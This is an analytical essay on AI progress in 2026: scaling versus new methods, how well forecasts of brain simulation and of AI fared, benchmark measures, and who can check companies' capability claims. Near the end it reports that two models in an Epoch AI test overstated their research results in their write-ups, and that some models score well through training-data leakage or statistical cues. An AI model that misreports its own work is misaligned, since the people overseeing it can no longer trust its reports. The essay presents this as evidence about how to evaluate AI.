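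Even if the acceleration is real, it may be temporary. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this account but considers it the leading explanation.

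gw's account fits the dates well, and it implies that the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Averaged over the four years from late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by very roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times. That average would be a safer basis for a forecast. But the account gives little support to the scaling-alone claim, because it attributes the gains to two years of research as well as larger training runs.

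### How much of the progress came from scale

Research on scaling laws itself produced a new idea that achieved what would otherwise have required much more computation. The idea was to train a smaller model on more text, which is far from a theory of intelligence. Before Chinchilla, DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and needed about the same computation. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. DeepMind would have needed about four times the computation to reach 1.94 by enlarging Gopher in its original proportions.

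For the field as a whole, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective computation of about 12- or 13-fold a year, with better methods supplying about two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

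That division covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, but Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all the training after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. Even if the change of tokens hid some improvement in pretraining, OpenAI's progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only needed to predict text better.

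In Ivanov's analysis of recent open models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year when the pretraining loss stayed the same, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

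Combining these estimates gives only a rough figure, since they come from different years and different models. If half of recent progress came through pretraining, and about three-fifths of pretraining's gains came from computation, then pretraining computation accounts for roughly 30% of recent progress. Computation's full share is larger, because reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time also use a great deal of it.

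Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over its most recent two years of data as over the two years before. It dates the speedup to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning became heavier. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI explains that it is hard to tell which new methods caused the improvement, because within a few months developers increased the computation that models use at run time, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning.

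Progress accelerated on three of Epoch AI's four measures but not on the fourth, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML. In WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of this kind. If so, some of the recent gains are specific to what developers chose to train for, which would weaken a claim about general intelligence. However, this evidence comes from only one benchmark.

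The companies also sped up at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks the simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Reinforcement learning can't explain the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss, however, because base models have not yet had any. OpenAI's 2026 acceleration and Anthropic's may therefore have different causes.

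Defenders of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning are forms of scaling, since both improve with more computation. Kaplan treated reinforcement learning this way in his talk, and the reply has some force. But researchers had to develop each method before anyone could scale it. They had to find rewards that a computer could check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests, and then show that training on them improved reasoning more widely. After that, adding computation helped a lot. If "scaling" covers whatever method is working at the time, no evidence could count against the scaling-alone claim.

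Computation at run time also raises a question of cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, but that the price of reaching any given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. A company could therefore spend heavily to get an impressive score one year and offer the same ability cheaply the next. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent gains probably don't come mainly from spending more on each answer. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models is doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

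Even a perfect record of spending would not completely separate the effect of scale from that of ideas, because many new methods bring substantial gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might save 10% of the computation in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Both the idea and the scale contribute to the saving, and any percentage split between them depends partly on how the analyst counts. The cleanest test of the scaling-alone claim would be to train a model with the methods of 2022 and the computation of 2026. This would be very expensive and probably produce a worse model than those already on sale, so companies have little reason to try it.

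AI's own contribution to research is a further complication. In a document for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI having dramatically accelerated progress, which it defines as twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, after reading a METR investigation of the company. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. nostalgebraist's explanation directly challenges hers, because a late start in reinforcement learning could produce the same doubling.

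If Cotra is right, companies can increasingly get new ideas by buying computation to run AI researchers, so the scaling-alone claim could come true indirectly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast without a shortage of computing power holding it back, though he considers such a shortage plausible later. It would come sooner if the best new methods work only at untried scales, because the AI researchers would have to wait for larger computers to test their ideas.

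## How forecasts of brain simulation and of AI turned out

People can score a forecast only if it states what will happen and by when, clearly enough that believers and sceptics would agree on the result. For example, they can score "an AI model will solve 90% of these problems by 31 December", but not "AI will transform science", which is too vague. Markram's ten-year promise had a date and a goal, so people can score it, although he never said how anyone would recognise a finished simulation.

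### How to score a forecast

Careful forecasters also give a probability. The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 20% and 60%, and only the first one happens. The average score is

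(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.41 / 3 ≈ 0.14

Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25, so this forecaster did better than a coin toss.

Markram gave no probability in his 2009 talk. If he meant 90%, his Brier score is 0.81, while a sceptic who gave his forecast a 5% chance of coming true gets 0.0025. But a single forecast is a poor guide to anyone's judgement, because even a good forecaster who gives many events a 7% chance should see about one in 14 of them happen.

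Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and forecasters usually give a central estimate and a range. Scoring these forecasts means checking how far the estimates were from the results and how often the results fell inside the ranges.

### Two reference classes

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases that shows how such things usually turn out. But AI fits at least two, and they support opposite conclusions.

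One reference class is ambitious science projects with a promised date. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Based on cases like that and Markram's, a forecaster should expect the next promise to be late or to fail. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy partly because he kept hearing the argument that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and everyone should correct for it.

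The other class is trends in computing. Since about 1940, when electronic computers arrived, the computing power a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every five or six years. Many people predicted that such trends were about to end, and most of them predicted it too early. A forecaster who relies on these cases should expect the current trend to continue.

Both classes have exceptions. The Human Genome Project was an ambitious science project that finished two years ahead of its original plan. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off in the mid-2000s, but people who cite computing trends tend to remember the ones that lasted.

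The past forecasts used to judge a claim should depend on the kind of claim it is. A forecast of next spring's score on a test that models have already taken many times should be compared with past trends. A predicted date for general intelligence is closer to Markram's promise to simulate a human brain, because nobody has reached the goal or knows how many steps remain. Markram went wrong partly because he relied on trends in computing to forecast a goal that depended mostly on biology.

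### The brain forecasts

Markram's forecast was far too high. His chart showed 100 billion simulated neurons in 2023, but Blue Brain's largest published cortex model, from 2024, has 4.2 million, about 1/24,000 as many.

A year before Markram's talk, the Oxford philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made more cautious estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They laid out a roadmap for scanning a particular person's brain and running a faithful copy of it on a computer, which is more than Markram promised. They estimated how much computing each level of detail would need and when a million dollars would buy it.

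| Level of detail | Operations per second | Cautious date | Optimistic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ (one exaflop) | 2042 | 2019 |
| Branches and ion channels | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemistry inside the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The cautious dates assume that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers. A billion dollars is three tenfold steps above a million, so a billion-dollar project could have the same computing power about 19 years earlier. For an exaflop, that means 2023. The first supercomputer to reach an exaflop on the standard test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the forecast, made 14 years earlier, was off by only about a year.

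The optimistic dates assumed that the largest supercomputers would keep growing tenfold every 3.7 years, and they were less accurate. Frontier arrived three years after the 2019 date and cost hundreds of times the million dollars in the table. Memory prices also fell more slowly than forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, but at that year's price of about $4 a gigabyte, that much memory would have cost around $32 million.

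The table's second row covers Markram's kind of model. Even with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom's method gives a date of 2022 at the earliest with the optimistic trend and 2049 with the cautious one. As a rough check, the 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer suggests that running a human brain at that level of detail in real time would take around 10²³ operations per second, about ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate.

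All these dates are for computing alone, and Sandberg and Bostrom knew that the biology was harder to predict. In their table, a tenfold error in any one number moves a date by only about five years, but the cautious date is 45 years later if a faithful copy needs the chemistry inside cells and not just simplified neurons. They asked the experts at their workshop which level of detail would be enough. Most chose something between the first and last rows of the table, and two thought a copy might need the state and location of proteins.

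*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) mainly concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating neurons' branches and ion channels is enough, with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. It is too early to judge those forecasts. The roadmap also found no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate at the time. Researchers could attempt it, but no one has yet met the roadmap's test, which was an emulated insect or snail that learns, ideally with a check that it remembers what the living animal had been taught. The 2024 fruit fly simulation, the best so far, doesn't learn.

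Sandberg and Bostrom deserve credit for listing what they didn't know. They adopted computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that designers of an untested technology should list their untested claims and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Szabo thought nobody should base an important decision on a proposal without such a list. Markram's promise would not have met this standard in 2009.

### The AI forecasts that were too low

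Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

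| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
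| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year when AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming. Todd's forecasts for both were more optimistic than most. He had expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they were more than three years ahead of that forecast.

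The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the researchers answered a question that gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 28 years ahead of the median estimate. He had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, which would give a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

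Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also overlooked that when scores grow by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects two more will be badly wrong. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

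Todd's review is limited because he scored his own forecasts and chose which others to discuss. One burst of progress would also raise the mathematics scores, the programming scores and the revenue together, so the six low forecasts are far less than six independent pieces of evidence. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and he finds none.

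Some forecasters did much better than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI compared the median answers to a survey about 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the best score had been 2% before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. The median was also right on a test of AI research engineering and fairly close on tests of software repair and computer use. It was clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models beat it by 20 percentage points. Months later, Todd still expected 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, so the mistake he attributes to almost everyone was partly specific to the people he compared himself with.

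The older record is mixed too. Six years after 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored their forecasts and judged them "just right" overall, even though AI could by then write school essays and still could not fold laundry. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Forecasts can look accurate on average across 32 milestones and still be years too slow for one important kind of ability.

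### Three measures and what each leaves out

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by paying skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the mostly software tasks and timing them. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

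When METR introduced the measure, its long-run trend was a doubling every seven months. Extending that trend for 20 months gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

so even a forecaster who trusted the trend would have been low by a factor of nearly four. The comparison is rough, because the set of tasks changed.

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with human time in nearly a straight line on METR's scale, so this objection applies less to growth since March 2025 than to earlier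 growth.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The tasks also differ from most real work, which depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

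Two AI companies have published figures from their own work, and these are much lower than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If a success rate of about half marks the horizon, the horizon for OpenAI's own research is around three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. The agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

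Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a far larger gap. He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and puts it at 26.7 hours on benchmarks for the best model in September but only about 12 minutes for agents inside OpenAI, a ratio of 133. But he derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, while Todd, writing in October, thought METR's own 80% figure was on track to reach only about 6 hours by the end of the year. Using 6 hours cuts the ratio to about 30, which still supports Naam's main point that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do reliably at work.

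METR's researchers have looked for this weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which may be why models' judgement lags behind their coding.

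*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring paid work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Anthropic's previous model.

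The index covers jobs that a freelancer can do from a written brief and a set of files. It leaves out work that needs long discussions with a client or a team, and most of the work employees do to decide which jobs are worth doing. A client who hires an agent with a 41% success rate also has to check every result, and the score doesn't include that work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

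ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model copes with situations it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March 2026 as a set of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to posts on Don't Worry About the Vase, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can change its score by about 30 points.

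The environments require almost no knowledge of the world, and a player can finish one without days of planning. A high score is good evidence against the complaint that models only repeat what they have seen, but it gives an employer little evidence of whether a model can run a project. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, and this one went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in eight months.

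### The AI forecasts that were too high

Todd's review covers a period when AI did unusually well, so it should be read alongside forecasts that failed. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with safety staff in the cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, so the technology did arrive, but city by city and much more slowly than Musk had forecast.

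Driving is a hard case because failures can be fatal. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road. A car that handles 99.9% of situations well would make an impressive demonstration but would be dangerous as a taxi. A time horizon, by contrast, only requires a model to succeed half the time.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake and cites it as evidence that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. One profession can't establish that for all the others, but it does show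 that a forecast about a skill, such as reading scans, can be reasonable even when a forecast about jobs based on it is wrong.

Company leaders have also set dates that were too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but that September it was not doing so across the software industry. Todd now thinks his own forecast, that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, could be too high.

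Forecasts that were too high were mostly about AI taking over whole jobs or how fast people would adopt it, while those that were too low were mostly about tasks with answers a computer can check. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on customers paying for AI's work and still grew faster than superforecasters expected. Even so, this pattern is a better guide than a general rule that AI forecasts are hype or that they are always too cautious.

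### Why one field missed and the other was underestimated

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the reverse. In 2008 they wrote that brain emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They were right about the final goals, since people still disagree about what would count as general intelligence. But AI researchers found many smaller things they could measure every few months. A forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath in August had a new score by December and could adjust, as Todd did. Pretraining loss gives AI developers a similar check during training.

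Markram's forecast could be checked only once, after ten years, and the growing neuron counts in the meantime did not show whether it would come true. The roadmap had proposed better checkpoints: a worm first, then an insect that learns, then a mouse. If the brain projects had adopted them in 2009, the failure to reproduce even a worm would have shown funders within a few years that simulating a human brain by 2019 was impossible.

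Frequent measurement makes forecasts easier to correct, but it doesn't make a field advance. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a better explanation of why fields advance. They divided the technologies that brain emulation needs into two groups. The first has large markets of its own, such as computer chips. The second includes technologies that hardly anyone else would pay for, such as scanning large volumes of brain tissue and working out from the images what each synapse does. They expected the second group to be the hardest to forecast because it depended on a few researchers and their grants. Their estimates for computing have held up fairly well, but the field fell behind on the biology.

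AI developers rely mainly on chips, electricity, existing text and tasks that a computer can grade. They can buy more of most of these, and each improved model brings in revenue to pay for the next. Forecasters who compared AI with ordinary science projects left out this feedback loop. The loop may weaken when more money can't solve the remaining problems, as was the case with working out the wiring of the cortex.

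The two records aren't quite comparable, however, because Markram forecast a final goal, while the AI forecasts in Todd's review are about steps along the way. The AI equivalent of Markram's forecast is a date for general intelligence, and early forecasts of that date did no better than his. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The newest of these forecasts, *AI 2027*, is almost due. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in 2025, and in it AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. Todd finds that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments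 deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date depends on a very uncertain estimate. The forecast will also be harder to score than one about FrontierMath results, because Lifland and his co-authors define the superhuman researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, and outsiders can't easily observe that preference.

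## Who checks AI capability claims

Most of the evidence behind a company's claims about its AI is on the company's own computers. How much anyone should believe those claims depends partly on who else can examine the evidence and what they can do if they disagree. The Human Brain Project also measured much of its own progress, but it had a public funder and needed things its critics could withhold.

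| | Human Brain Project | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The consortium and the European Commission | The company |
| Who measures progress | The project and the Commission's reviewers | The company, benchmark makers, and evaluators the company chooses |
| Who can publish a bad result | Reviewers, mediators and critics, including some members | Anyone who tests a released model, and invited evaluators, subject to redactions |
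| Who can withhold something the claimant needs | The Commission, national funders and laboratories with data | Investors, customers, staff and governments |

An AI company can revise its goal without asking a public funder. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined general intelligence as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check the profits, but a company might earn that much from a very popular product that couldn't do most intellectual work.

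### What critics can withhold

In 2014 neuroscientists could put pressure on the Human Brain Project by withholding partnering money and data. Academic critics of AI companies have no comparable leverage, because the companies fund research from investment and revenue, employ their own scientists and have already collected a great deal of text. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted the case for scaling, but the companies did not need their grants or data.

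Customers have more power because a business that finds a model useless can stop paying for it within weeks. Large brain-simulation projects had no customers who could do the same. The risk of losing customers makes it hard to exaggerate a model's current abilities for long. It is a much weaker check on claims about general intelligence, because customers pay for today's abilities and have little reason to investigate the next model's.

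Staff can resign and speak out. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading laboratories were racing to build systems they might lose control of. Companies can easily replace one researcher, but they would find it harder to replace a large group that left at once.

### Reasons to claim too much, and too little

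Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, reports that private investment in AI was about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013. She describes a "novelty trap", in which plentiful funding and impatient investors encourage researchers to exaggerate how fast and original their work is and to play down safety and reliability problems. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition test ImageNet to get a better score for its marketing.

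The sums are far larger now. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price is worth $17.5 billion, more than twenty times what the Human Brain Project received in ten years. Going public also makes some exaggerations riskier, because American investors can sue a company over false statements in the documents it files to sell its shares. Markram risked his reputation and his position, but nobody had bought shares because of his TED talk.

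Companies also have reasons to reveal less than they know. Publishing details of a new training method helps competitors, and some results could help people who want to misuse AI. A company may prefer not to announce that it has crossed one of its own warning thresholds, because the announcement invites demands for stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a possible example. In public, the company reported a large speed-up in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

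The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty is many times larger, and readers would have learned more from "roughly two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose its words to avoid admitting this.

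### Testing the idea of deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for distant promises that nobody can yet verify. Ordinary hype is about a product that will soon appear, so people find out fairly quickly whether it works. Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capitalists a central role in deep hype, writing that they fund companies with no immediate profit in the hope of very fast growth and explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

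Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a vague promise lets its backers change direction after a disappointment. The Human Brain Project fits this theory well. Markram's target date moved from 2019 to 2023, and the consortium later abandoned the goal but kept the phrase "digital twin".

The paper's account of deep hype fits AI less well now than in 2025. It describes the arrival of general intelligence as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but some of the most detailed forecasts now give an earlier date. It also describes deep hype as often failing to deliver tangible progress, but since 2025 scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, and AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

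Some of the paper's own examples can be checked too. The paper quotes Sam Altman's 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. The timeline is vague, but the prediction could still prove wrong.

Belsunces Gonçalves is right that companies profit from vagueness about general intelligence, and the recent results don't remove that incentive. The theory's weakness is that it also treats warnings of catastrophe as hype, on the ground that they make technology leaders look like responsible guardians. If both optimism and alarm confirm the theory, it is hard to think of a company statement that would count against it. Someone still has to check whether a particular claim is true.

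### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof requires the least trust in whoever produced it. The author writes it in a language precise enough for a program to check each step. In Lean, the language used for several of the 2026 proofs, a small program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from an axiom, a definition or something already proved.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2j and 2k, and

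2j + 2k = 2(j + k)

which is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that the rule used in the equation is valid and that the result matches the definition.

OpenAI's models used the same method on a much larger scale in October 2026, when they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, it was in Lean a day later, and the company published both versions on 26 October. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. That proof also came with a Lean version. Anyone with the files can run the checker without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument.

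People still have to read the statement of the theorem. If the small proof had defined an even number as four times a whole number, Lean would have accepted an almost identical proof, but the theorem would have been about multiples of four. For a famous conjecture this risk is small, because the statement is far shorter than the proof and many specialists know what it should be.

A formal proof in Lean also can't show whether a mathematician suggested the approach, how much the computation cost, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. A model that solves five of ten famous problems is much more capable than one that solves five of a thousand, but both would produce five correct proofs.

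The 2026 proofs are therefore conclusive evidence that AI can solve some major open problems, but weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. They are not evidence of how well AI does work that a program can't check, which includes most office work.

### Benchmarks from outside the company

A benchmark covers more kinds of work, but its score is only as reliable as its questions. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault and has to write a repair, which the benchmark then tests. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by paying programmers to remove unfair problems from an earlier version.

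OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

These faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every correct repair, that a model remembers the answers to another 100, and that it can really solve 60% of problems. It scores

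(0 + 100 + 0.6 × 350) / 500 = 62%

which happens to look about right. An equally capable model that had never seen the 100 problems would score

(0 + 0.6 × 450) / 500 = 54%

and a customer comparing the two would conclude that the first was better. Outsiders can find the bad tests by reading them, but usually only the developer knows what was in the training data. OpenAI deserves some credit for publicising the problem, although by then the benchmark was of little use to it.

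Models can also do well for the wrong reasons even without data leakage. Thais cites a study by Niven and Kao of BERT, an early language model that had done well on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had learned to use statistical cues, such as words that appeared more often in correct answers. When the researchers removed the cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

In October 2026, Epoch AI dealt with leaks in another way. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it chose a training method that people had invented too recently for two of the models to have seen, and asked the models to invent something as good. It scored each model by how much of the human method's improvement over the ordinary method it achieved. If the ordinary method scored 50 and the human method 60, a model that achieved 15% of the improvement would score 51.5, and one that achieved 2% would score 50.2.

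GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2%, although each had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have been badly misled, which is a practical problem for companies whose AI now does much of their research.

The test covered one research problem, and companies have released stronger models since. Such a test also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI tried two newer models that already knew about the human method, and they did better, but this may be partly because they knew the method and didn't have to invent one.

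Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. Judging open-ended work this way takes a lot of experts' time, so it will probably remain rarer than automatic scoring.

### Repeating the result

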